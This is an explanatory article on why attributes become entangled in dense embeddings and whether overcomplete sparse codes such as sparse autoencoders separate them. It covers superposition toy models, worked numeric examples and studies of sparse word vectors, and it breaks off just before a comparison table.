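# Why attributes are entangled in dense embeddings, and whether overcomplete sparse codes separate them

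## Dense embeddings, attributes and sparse autoencoders

A dense embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes to represent a text, an image or a single word. The list usually has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, most of them non-zero. Inputs with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for search and classification, but nobody can tell what an individual entry measures by looking at it. An attribute is a property that a person can name and label, such as past tense, positive sentiment or a smile in a photograph. Each attribute typically affects many entries, and each entry depends on many attributes. One proposed remedy is to re-encode the embedding as a much longer vector with very few non-zero entries, in the hope that each attribute gets its own entry. The same problem and remedy apply to activations, the vectors that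 a neural network computes at its inner layers.

### How training shapes an embedding

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe a recipe for text that has stayed much the same for years. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads the text and outputs one vector per word or word fragment. A pooling step, such as averaging, merges these into a single vector. Further training then adjusts the network on pairs of related texts, for instance a question and a passage that answers it. For a text $x$, a related text $y^+$ and $N$ unrelated texts $y_i^-$, training minimises

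$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, normally their dot product or their cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1), and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the embeddings of related texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart.

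This formula doesn't refer to any single coordinate. Rotating every embedding in the collection in the same way changes the coordinates but leaves every dot product, every cosine and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore gives no reason for tense to sit in coordinate 12 rather than spread over all of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about word embeddings. Multiplying them by a random invertible matrix $M$ and applying $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. Some layers apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. This encourages the model's features (the properties that it encodes, whether or not they match anything a person would name) to line up with coordinates, though often they still don't.

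### Attributes as directions

If single coordinates mean little, an attribute may instead correspond to a direction. In some word embeddings, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed vector turns masculine words into feminine ones. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalizes this idea, an embedding is a weighted sum of feature directions. Elhage and colleagues expect this structure because the next layer of a network starts with a linear function, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

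The evidence that attributes correspond to single directions is good for some attributes and bad for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, gender, plurals and truthfulness in various language models. It also lists days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on a spiral. The word-analogy result is less reliable than its reputation suggests. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger one.

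The standard tool for finding such directions is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict an attribute from the embedding $x$. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ and compares the result with a threshold. Its accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the attribute. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a white or a black stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

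A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it does not show that the model uses it, nor does it supply a direction for editing. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that a linear classifier can separate the classes, that a concept has a consistent direction, and that concept vectors add up to composite concepts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that a probe's weights and an editing direction are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of $d$ numbers. This difference affects what "entangled" means.

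### Three meanings of "entangled"

Writers shift between three meanings of "entangled". For example, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, applies it in a single sentence both to neurons that respond to unrelated concepts and to edits that disturb several features at once.

In the mildest sense of entanglement, one coordinate responds to several attributes. Take an embedding of two numbers in which past tense adds (0.6, 0.8) and positive sentiment adds (0.8, −0.6). A positive sentence in the past tense gets (1.4, 0.2), and its first number is high because both attributes raise it. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe text embeddings this way in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, with each feature spread over several dimensions and each dimension responding to several features. This mixing is nearly harmless by itself. The two directions in the example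 are at right angles, so the dot product of (1.4, 0.2) with the tense direction is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, which is the amount of past tense that was added. Rotating the axes to line up with the two directions removes the mixing.

Attributes are harder to read separately when their directions overlap. If past tense adds (1, 0) and positive sentiment adds (0.6, 0.8), a positive sentence in the present tense is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the tense direction is 0.6, even though the sentence isn't in the past tense. This false signal is called interference. A probe can still detect tense correctly with weights (1, −0.75), which give 1 for the tense direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the sentiment direction.

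That same probe works badly for editing. Adding (1, −0.75) to a sentence's embedding raises its tense by about 1.56 but also lowers its sentiment by about 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) changes tense alone. This is the remaining sense of "entangled", that changing one attribute changes another, and it can occur even when the attributes' directions don't overlap. Suppose the first coordinate of a photograph's embedding is exactly "smiling" and the second exactly "young", and that 70% of the smiling people in the available photographs are young, against 30% of the others. A common way to find an editing direction is to subtract the average embedding of one group from that of the other, which here gives (1, 0.7) − (0, 0.3) = (1, 0.4). Adding this to a photograph's embedding makes the face smile but also moves it 0.4 of the way towards young. This shift comes from the correlation in the photographs,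 so changing the coordinates, which already separate the two attributes, won't remove it.

### More directions than dimensions

Rotations and weighted sums cannot separate all the attributes when there are more attributes than dimensions. If formality is added to the overlapping pair, along (0, 1), a weighted sum that measures tense without interference must give zero on both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Only the weights (0, 0) do this, and they give zero for tense as well. Storing more features than dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles, is called superposition.

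The case for an overcomplete code is weaker when there are fewer attributes than embedding dimensions. Given labels for a modest number of attributes, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) fits one direction to each, all orthogonal, using a formula that needs no iterative training. Because an orthogonal set cannot have more directions than the space has dimensions, the paper uses a sparse autoencoder to go beyond that limit.

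The wider code requires an overcomplete dictionary, a set of directions more numerous than the dimensions of the space. Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) point out in *Learning Overcomplete Representations* that the representation of an input in an overcomplete set is not unique. With the three directions above, (0.6, 0.8) can be written as one unit of sentiment, as 0.6 of tense plus 0.8 of formality, or as any blend of the two. An overcomplete dictionary is therefore not strictly a basis, because the members of a basis are linearly independent and give every vector exactly one set of coordinates. People still often call it an "overcomplete basis", and O'Neill and colleagues write of a "higher-dimensional sparse basis".

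Sparsity breaks the tie in favour of sentiment alone, which uses one direction, while the alternative uses two. In practice, most methods penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients (the L1 norm), which is easier to minimise than the number of directions used. This sum is also lower for sentiment alone, at 1 compared with 1.4 for the alternative.

Choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum doesn't always give the right answer. A formal, past-tense sentence with neutral sentiment is (1, 1), and its true coefficients sum to 2. But 1.25 of sentiment plus 0.25 of tense also gives (1, 1), and these coefficients sum to only 1.5. This happens because sentiment and formality overlap by 0.8. Such large overlaps are easier to avoid in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, as Elhage and colleagues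 note. Low overlap does not solve the case where two features always occur together in the data. Zhao observes that a method that only reconstructs unlabelled data cannot reliably tell such features apart without further assumptions.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Sparse coding, the older approach, searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied it to sentence vectors of 500 numbers, with the stated aim of disentangling them. It rewrote each vector as 2,000 numbers, only a fixed few of which could be nonzero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that produces the code in one pass.

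Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the version that many later papers start from. The encoder takes an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers and computes a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ larger than $d$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and together with the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ it works as a threshold: a latent stays at zero unless its score is high enough. The decoder is purely linear,

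$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

so the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and the latents say how much of each to add. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. The loss uses no labels. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns.

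In this example forward pass, the decoder columns are the three directions from before: tense (1, 0), formality (0, 1) and sentiment (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are five times these directions, every encoder bias is −4.05, the decoder bias is zero, and $\lambda$ = 0.1. The input is a purely positive sentence, (0.6, 0.8).

| | Tense | Formality | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before bias | 3 | 4 | 5 |
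| Score after bias | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Latent after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The decoder returns 0.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.57, 0.76). The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, so the loss is 0.0975. The same encoder also correctly encodes a sentence that is only past-tense or only formal, so each of the three attributes gets its own latent even though the embedding has two dimensions. Weighted sums alone could not separate the attributes this way, as the tense example showed, so the encoder needs the threshold too. A linear probe with the same weights and threshold would distinguish these three sentences equally well, but it would need labels to learn those values.

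Even in this toy example, the latent reads 0.95 when the true amount of sentiment is 1. The L1 penalty pushes readings below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. Here, a perfect reading would give a loss of 0.1, slightly more than the 0.0975 for a reading of 0.95. The threshold also worked only because one attribute was present at a time. For the formal past-tense sentence (1, 1), the latents are 0.95, 0.95 and 2.95, and the strongest response comes from sentiment, which is absent.

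The main alternative to the L1 penalty is TopK, which *ELROND* (2026) describes as keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero. The designer fixes the number of active latents directly instead of using a penalty term. With encoder rows equal to the three directions and no bias, the positive sentence scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For $k$ = 1, TopK keeps only the last score, and the reconstruction is exact. O'Neill and colleagues chose TopK to avoid shrinkage. But TopK gives every input the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the input is.

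The ratio $m/d$, called the expansion factor, is 1.5 in the toy example. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a factor of 12, from 1,024 numbers to 12,288, and its reconstructions keep over 92% of the variance in the embeddings. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or word fragment), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The larger SAEs also wasted more latents. About 2% of those in the smallest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest.

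### The proposal

The case for using SAEs on embeddings rests on three claims: dense embeddings mix attributes, a wider sparse code makes those attributes easier to separate, and the result is weakly disentangled. A representation is disentangled when its coordinates match the separate factors that vary in the data. Some papers make much stronger claims. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that SAEs undo the mixing of unrelated meanings in single neurons, and *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a code in which each attribute activates its own small set of latents. The third claim is only for weak disentanglement because the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few latents, and separate attributes are at best a by-product. When two attributes tend to occur together, encoding both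 in one shared latent can use fewer active latents than encoding them separately. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports substantial overlap of this kind between the codes for different concepts in an image generator, and adds a training term that uses concept labels to separate them.

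## A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied how features become mixed in a network so small that its whole embedding fits on a flat drawing. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses this list to $m$ numbers and then rebuilds it:

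$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the embedding, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. To read feature $i$ back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$. Some features are also more useful than others in real networks. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful in a network that sorts dogs by breed.

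In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and an embedding of two numbers. When the features were always present, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important ones and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

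The ReLU makes this possible. For the same network without it, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum measures interference and grows with every overlap between directions. Elhage and colleagues note that in a linear network, interference always cancels the gain from storing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, and with a single feature active at value 1, the interference term becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. This term is zero when the overlap is negative, or when it is positive but small enough for a negative bias to cancel.

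### Reading the pentagon

Features 1 to 5 are in order around the circle, and each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. The table shows the readouts before the bias and ReLU are applied, when each active feature has value 1.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
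|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readouts. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the false signals at features 2 and 5, but it would lower the correct readout to 0.69. Lengthening all five directions to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 makes the readout exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four. Elhage and colleagues saw the same adjustment in their trained pentagons, whose corners lay outside the unit circle. The adjustment is exact only for features at full strength, so a feature with value 0.5 has a readout of 0.28.

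When two neighbouring features are active, the adjusted network identifies them correctly but outputs 1.45 for both. When features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. No decoder can fix this, because $W_1 + W_3 = 0.62\,W_2$, so the embedding is identical to the one feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.62.

Such failures add little to the average error if they are rare enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that every feature is equally important and has value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p$ = 0.05, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, and the adjusted pentagon has an average squared error of about 0.03 per input. Storing two features perfectly and guessing the average for the other three gives an error of 0.14. The pentagon does worse at $p$ = 0.5, where 81% of inputs contain two or more features. Its error is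 then 1.5, compared with 0.75 for storing only two features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of rarity more simply, with two features in a single dimension. One feature adds 1 to the embedding and the other subtracts 1. The ReLU readout fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both read zero. If each feature is present with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the average error is $2p^2$. Dropping one of the features instead gives an average error of $p$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and for features present in one input in a hundred the error is 0.0002 rather than 0.01. A purely linear readout gains nothing from rarity here, since it explains at most half of each feature's variance for every value of $p$.

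### Sudden changes in storage

Elhage and colleagues mapped when a network switches from dropping a feature to storing it in a shared dimension. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs containing each feature from 100% down to 1%. The second feature was either absent from the embedding, alone in the dimension, or sharing the dimension with the first feature, with the two pointing in opposite directions. The boundaries between these states were sharp, which a direct calculation of the loss for each arrangement explains. As sparsity changes, the losses of two arrangements cross, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water.

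The pentagon has a similar threshold. When one of its five features becomes slightly rarer than the rest, the other directions shift towards it. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement puts the other four in two opposite pairs and no longer represents the rare one.

Related models also link the sharing of dimensions to rarity, but with different boundaries. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats each feature as receiving a fraction of a dimension, which is two fifths in the pentagon. According to Shi and colleagues' account of the result, features of intermediate importance receive such fractions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values. A feature present in 5% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 18, whereas one present in half of them has a kurtosis of 1 and gets a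 whole dimension or none. Shi and colleagues also report a later calculation by Tom McGrath for the network with two features and one dimension. It adds a "confused" state, in which frequent and important features point the same way, so the embedding holds only their sum.

A wider code can separate features that are rare and mostly appear alone. The toy network's readout has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so an SAE with five latents could recover the five features from the two-number embedding by using the same directions and thresholds. But the toy network learned those directions by comparing its output with the true features, whereas an SAE is trained only on the embeddings and has to infer both the directions and the features. The extra width also can't help when the embedding itself is ambiguous, as it is when features 1 and 3 appear together.

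### Do real embeddings add up?

The toy network mixes features by construction, because $h = Wx$ makes its embedding a sum of feature directions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. The premise that real embeddings are also sums of feature directions can be checked directly. If it holds, the embedding of a picture showing two objects should resemble the sum of the embeddings of two pictures that each show one of the objects.

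Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran this test on ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network. They had GPT-4 generate pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. They then added the network's representations of the two single-object pictures and used cosine similarity to compare the sum with its representation of the combined picture. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat, and both together. Across ten such sets, the sum matched the combined picture better than a baseline taken from the single-object pictures alone (p < 10⁻⁵). The same comparison on raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network, not the images. In a version of the word-analogy test, adding the representations of elephant and pink ball and subtracting that of ball gave a result close to pink elephant.

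The test used only ten sets of pictures. Adding two representations also averages out some of what is peculiar to each picture, which could raise the similarity by itself, although the null result on pixels suggests this isn't the full explanation. More fundamentally, the test doesn't show that ViT-B/16 stores more features than it has dimensions. Klindt and colleagues use "superposition" in an older sense, from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B. Representations can add in this way even when a network has more dimensions than features. The test therefore supports only the toy network's starting assumption that features add.

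### Mixed coordinates with room to spare

Single coordinates of real networks often respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples from the image classifier ResNet50, in which one neuron fires for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Crowding can produce such neurons, but they can also arise without it. In the simplest example, described earlier, tense and sentiment lie on perpendicular directions that don't line up with the axes, and rotating the axes removes the mixing.

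The contrastive loss used for text embeddings doesn't discourage such mixing, because rotating the embeddings leaves the loss unchanged. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for any objective that depends only on the dot products or distances between embeddings. *CCAR* (2026) points out that rotation still leaves the loss unchanged when labels decide which inputs count as related, as long as the loss compares embeddings only with each other.

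Older word vectors are even less constrained. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe fix the vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch the space as well as rotate it. Stretching can change the angle between two attributes. For example, tripling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The objective has the same value for both versions, provided that the context vectors trained alongside the word vectors change to compensate, so it doesn't determine whether the two attributes overlap.

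Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of training that does favour particular axes. They took SimCLR, a standard method for learning image embeddings from pairs of altered copies of the same picture, and added a ReLU to its output so that no entry could be negative. The embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this constraint, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second has a negative entry. Almost every entry of the ordinary embeddings was non-zero. In the constrained ones, about 90% of entries were zero for any given image, and the images that most strongly activated a given coordinate were much more alike. The constraint also wasted some capacity, and in one case 86 of the 512 coordinates were zero for every image.

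A sparse autoencoder favours particular axes in a similar way, because its sparsity penalty changes under rotation. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. An SAE can therefore remove mixing that comes only from arbitrary axes, even if it has no more latents than dimensions. This means that making coordinates easier to interpret doesn't prove that the original features were crowded.

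Rotation can't be the full explanation for every layer. ResNet50 applies a ReLU to each coordinate just before the layer that contains the lipstick neuron, so that layer's axes are not interchangeable. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirm in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates stand out even in a transformer's main data stream, where theory gives no coordinate a special role. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately.

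Neurons can also become mixed by chance. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show with theory and experiments that a network can put several features on one neuron even when it has enough neurons for all of them. The weights are random before training, so each feature happens to match one neuron slightly better than the rest. Training strengthens that match, and a pressure towards sparse activity can leave the feature on only that neuron. If two features start with the same best-matching neuron, both may stay on it. With $m$ neurons, a given pair of features starts on the same one with probability $1/m$, so $n$ features produce about $n^2/2m$ such pairs. A network with 256 features and 4,096 neurons, sixteen times as many as it needs, would have about eight such pairs.

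A shared neuron can be stable for the same reason that storing features in opposite directions added little loss in the toy network. If one feature raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it, the ReLU in the readout removes the interference unless both features are present. An SAE could give these two features separate latents, one that responds to positive values of the neuron and one that responds to negative values.

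Crowding, arbitrary axes or a chance collision could each make a neuron respond to both lipstick and wild boars, and it is hard to tell which is responsible from the neuron's responses alone. Of the three, only crowding requires more features than dimensions.

### Attributes that occur together

The discussion so far has treated features as independent, but real attributes seldom are. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that were always present or absent together, although their exact values varied independently. When there was room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed them side by side, and features that never occurred together got opposite directions. When room was most limited, a pair $a$ and $b$ merged into a single direction for $a + b$, and the network discarded the difference $a - b$.

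More pairs merged as each pair appeared in more of the inputs. With three such pairs in two dimensions, all six features kept their own directions when each pair was present in under about 5% of inputs. One pair merged at 5–15%, and all three had merged by about 25%. Once a pair has merged, no code, however wide, can recover the separate values, because the embedding no longer contains the difference between them.

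Overlap between related features can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. They split Wikipedia articles into about 1.8 million blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. Each word was one feature, so the true features were known, but their correlations came from ordinary writing.

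For example, the network used these correlations to reconstruct the word "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network barely reconstructed it. On real blocks, it explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the blocks containing "Beatles". The band members' surnames raise the readout for "Beatles", which is correct in most texts. When the surnames appear without the band's name, a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. "December" raises the readout for "Christmas" in the same way.

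The months formed a circle, as they do in real language models, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. None of their directions were perpendicular, but a linear readout still explained 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because it works without a ReLU to filter out interference. A network with 800 dimensions stored the 522 most frequent words this way, while 4,073 others could be recovered only with the ReLU.

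This arrangement also has a smaller sum of squared weights. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length about 1 makes the sum about 10,000, while projecting the words onto their 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence makes it only 200. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training, therefore favors this arrangement. Related words formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but the clusters returned at the larger size once Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

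These results differ from those of Elhage and colleagues, whose networks separated correlated features when they could. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, each member of a pair varied considerably on its own, so merging the two lost a lot of information. In real text, a moderate number of broader patterns accounts for much of the variation in thousands of words. The newer result is probably the better guide for text embeddings, although its data, a record of which words occur in a block of text, is far simpler than what a language model represents.

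The same overlap is a disadvantage when attributes appear in unusual combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model has to recover each feature without the one it usually appears with. A wider code may still separate "Christmas" from "December", since the data include December without Christmas and occasionally Christmas without December.

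As Zhao observes, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two attributes that always appear together. The sparsity penalty also favours merging them. Suppose one attribute adds (1, 0) to the embedding and the other adds (0, 1), so that every input is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). A single latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs both inputs exactly, with a penalty of 1.41. Two latents, one per attribute, also reconstruct them exactly, but with a penalty of 2. Adding more latents changes neither penalty. Separating the attributes would require labels or new data in which one appears without the other.

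This pressure can arise even when attributes are uncorrelated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAEs mix two features because of how often they occur together. Two attributes that each appear independently in 80% of inputs have zero correlation, yet they occur together in 64% of inputs. Two that appear only in the same 1% of inputs are perfectly correlated but occur together far less often. On this account, the common pair creates the stronger pressure towards a shared latent, even though many inputs contain only one of its attributes.

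## Word vectors recoded as longer, sparse vectors

Sparse overcomplete codes come from the study of vision. The primary visual cortex of mammals contains neurons called simple cells, which respond to light and dark bands at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether such responses would follow from describing natural images with as few active elements as possible. They modelled a small patch of an image as a weighted sum:

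$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The elements $\phi_i$ are small pictures that all patches share, and the coefficients $a_i$ give the amount of each element in one patch. The algorithm alternated between finding the coefficients for each patch, which is called sparse coding, and adjusting the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error. The sparsity penalties that Olshausen and Field tried included the L1 norm, which many SAEs still use.

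After the algorithm had trained on about 400,000 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, most of the elements looked like short bands at various angles and scales, much like the patterns that excite simple cells, although the objective has no term for edges or bands. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that cover the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also ran a test that isn't possible with real photographs. They built artificial images from components they had chosen, and the algorithm recovered those components, even ones that overlapped.

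Olshausen and Field used "overcomplete" to mean having more elements than the input has meaningful dimensions, which can be fewer than its pixels. Their main dictionary had 192 elements for patches of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, and a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), used 144 elements for 144 pixels. Filtering removes the finest detail before training, which leaves only about 100 independent dimensions in a 16 × 16 patch, according to Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009). They describe the earlier dictionaries as overcomplete by a factor of two. Similarly, an embedding of 300 numbers may vary in far fewer than 300 independent ways, so a code with fewer than 300 elements could still be overcomplete.

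Olshausen and Field wanted the extra elements for compactness. They conjectured that a few descriptors are enough for any one image if the set to choose from is large. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), added that when elements overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the image, so an element's activity is no longer a purely linear function of the image. The neurons called simple cells also deviate mildly from linearity. Olshausen and Field did not aim to separate attributes that a person would name.

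In the 2009 paper, a much wider dictionary contained new kinds of elements as well as more of the old kind. With 100 elements, nearly all were the familiar bands, and each patch used about 20 of them. With 1,024 elements and only 1% of them active, three families appeared: long ridges, round blobs and gratings. A blob can overlap an edge considerably and still stay inactive, because a ridge describes the edge better. Demanding more sparsity had a similar effect, so the change wasn't due to width alone.

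### The word intrusion test

The true components of a word vector are unknown, so the word-vector studies used the word intrusion test to judge a code. The test comes from research on topic models, which are statistical models that group words by subject. The experimenter picks one coordinate, takes the four words with the highest values on it and adds an intruder, a word that scores low on this coordinate but high on another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to find the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time. For example, in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity".

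Murphy and colleagues (2012) reported the highest score. Klindt and colleagues recount that Murphy's team took statistics on how strongly words are associated with their contexts and factorised them into sparse vectors with no negative entries. Judges found the intruder in 92% of cases, compared with 46% for dense vectors of 300 numbers from singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress such statistics. The sparse and dense vectors did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans, so the sparse vectors apparently held much the same information in a more readable form.

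That result is weak evidence about overcomplete codes, because both methods compress a large table of word statistics instead of re-encoding a dense embedding as a longer vector. A sparse, non-negative code can evidently be very readable without being overcomplete.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used sparse coding to make four published sets of word vectors 10 or 20 times longer. GloVe and word2vec vectors went from 300 numbers to 3,000, and two other sets went from 50 to 500 and from 48 to 960. The version they gave to judges allowed negative entries. They wrote one question for each of the 25 coordinates with the greatest variance in each set, before and after recoding. Three judges answered all 100 questions in each condition, and their average accuracy rose from 57% before recoding to 71% after. This gain is about two standard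 errors if one counts questions rather than individual judgements, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These codes were sparse relative to their length, but a reader trying to work out what a vector records about a word would have about as many non-zero entries to check as in the original, or more. About 91% of the entries in the recoded GloVe vectors were zero, leaving roughly 270 non-zero entries per word, compared with 300 in the original. The vectors that grew from 48 to 960 entries had about 67 non-zero entries per word, more than the original 48.

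Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the search with a sparse autoencoder. It turned 300 numbers into 1,000, each between 0 and 1. Its loss added two penalties to the reconstruction error. One applied to any latent whose average over all words exceeded 0.15. This alone doesn't force sparsity, because a latent can have a low average by being weakly active for every word. The other penalty dealt with that case:

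$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_h z_h(x)\,\bigl(1 - z_h(x)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of word vectors and $z_h(x)$ is the value of latent $h$ for the vector $x$. If a latent is 0.5 for each of four words, its average is 0.5 and each word adds 0.25 to the sum. If it is 1 for two of the words and 0 for the other two, its average is still 0.5 but the penalty is zero. Training therefore pushes the values of each latent towards 0 or 1.

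Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger and stricter intrusion test. They drew 300 coordinates at random from each set of vectors, instead of picking those with the greatest variance, and took the majority answer of three online workers. The original GloVe vectors scored 23%, barely above guessing, and the new code scored 68%. For word2vec, the score rose from 26% to 75%. The low scores for the original vectors make sense because GloVe and word2vec training doesn't favour any particular axes. Faruqui and colleagues probably got 57% for dense vectors partly because of how they chose coordinates, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

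### Does the length explain the gain?

Subramanian and colleagues also ran Faruqui and colleagues' method on the same vectors, with the same output length of 1,000. The table shows the results together.

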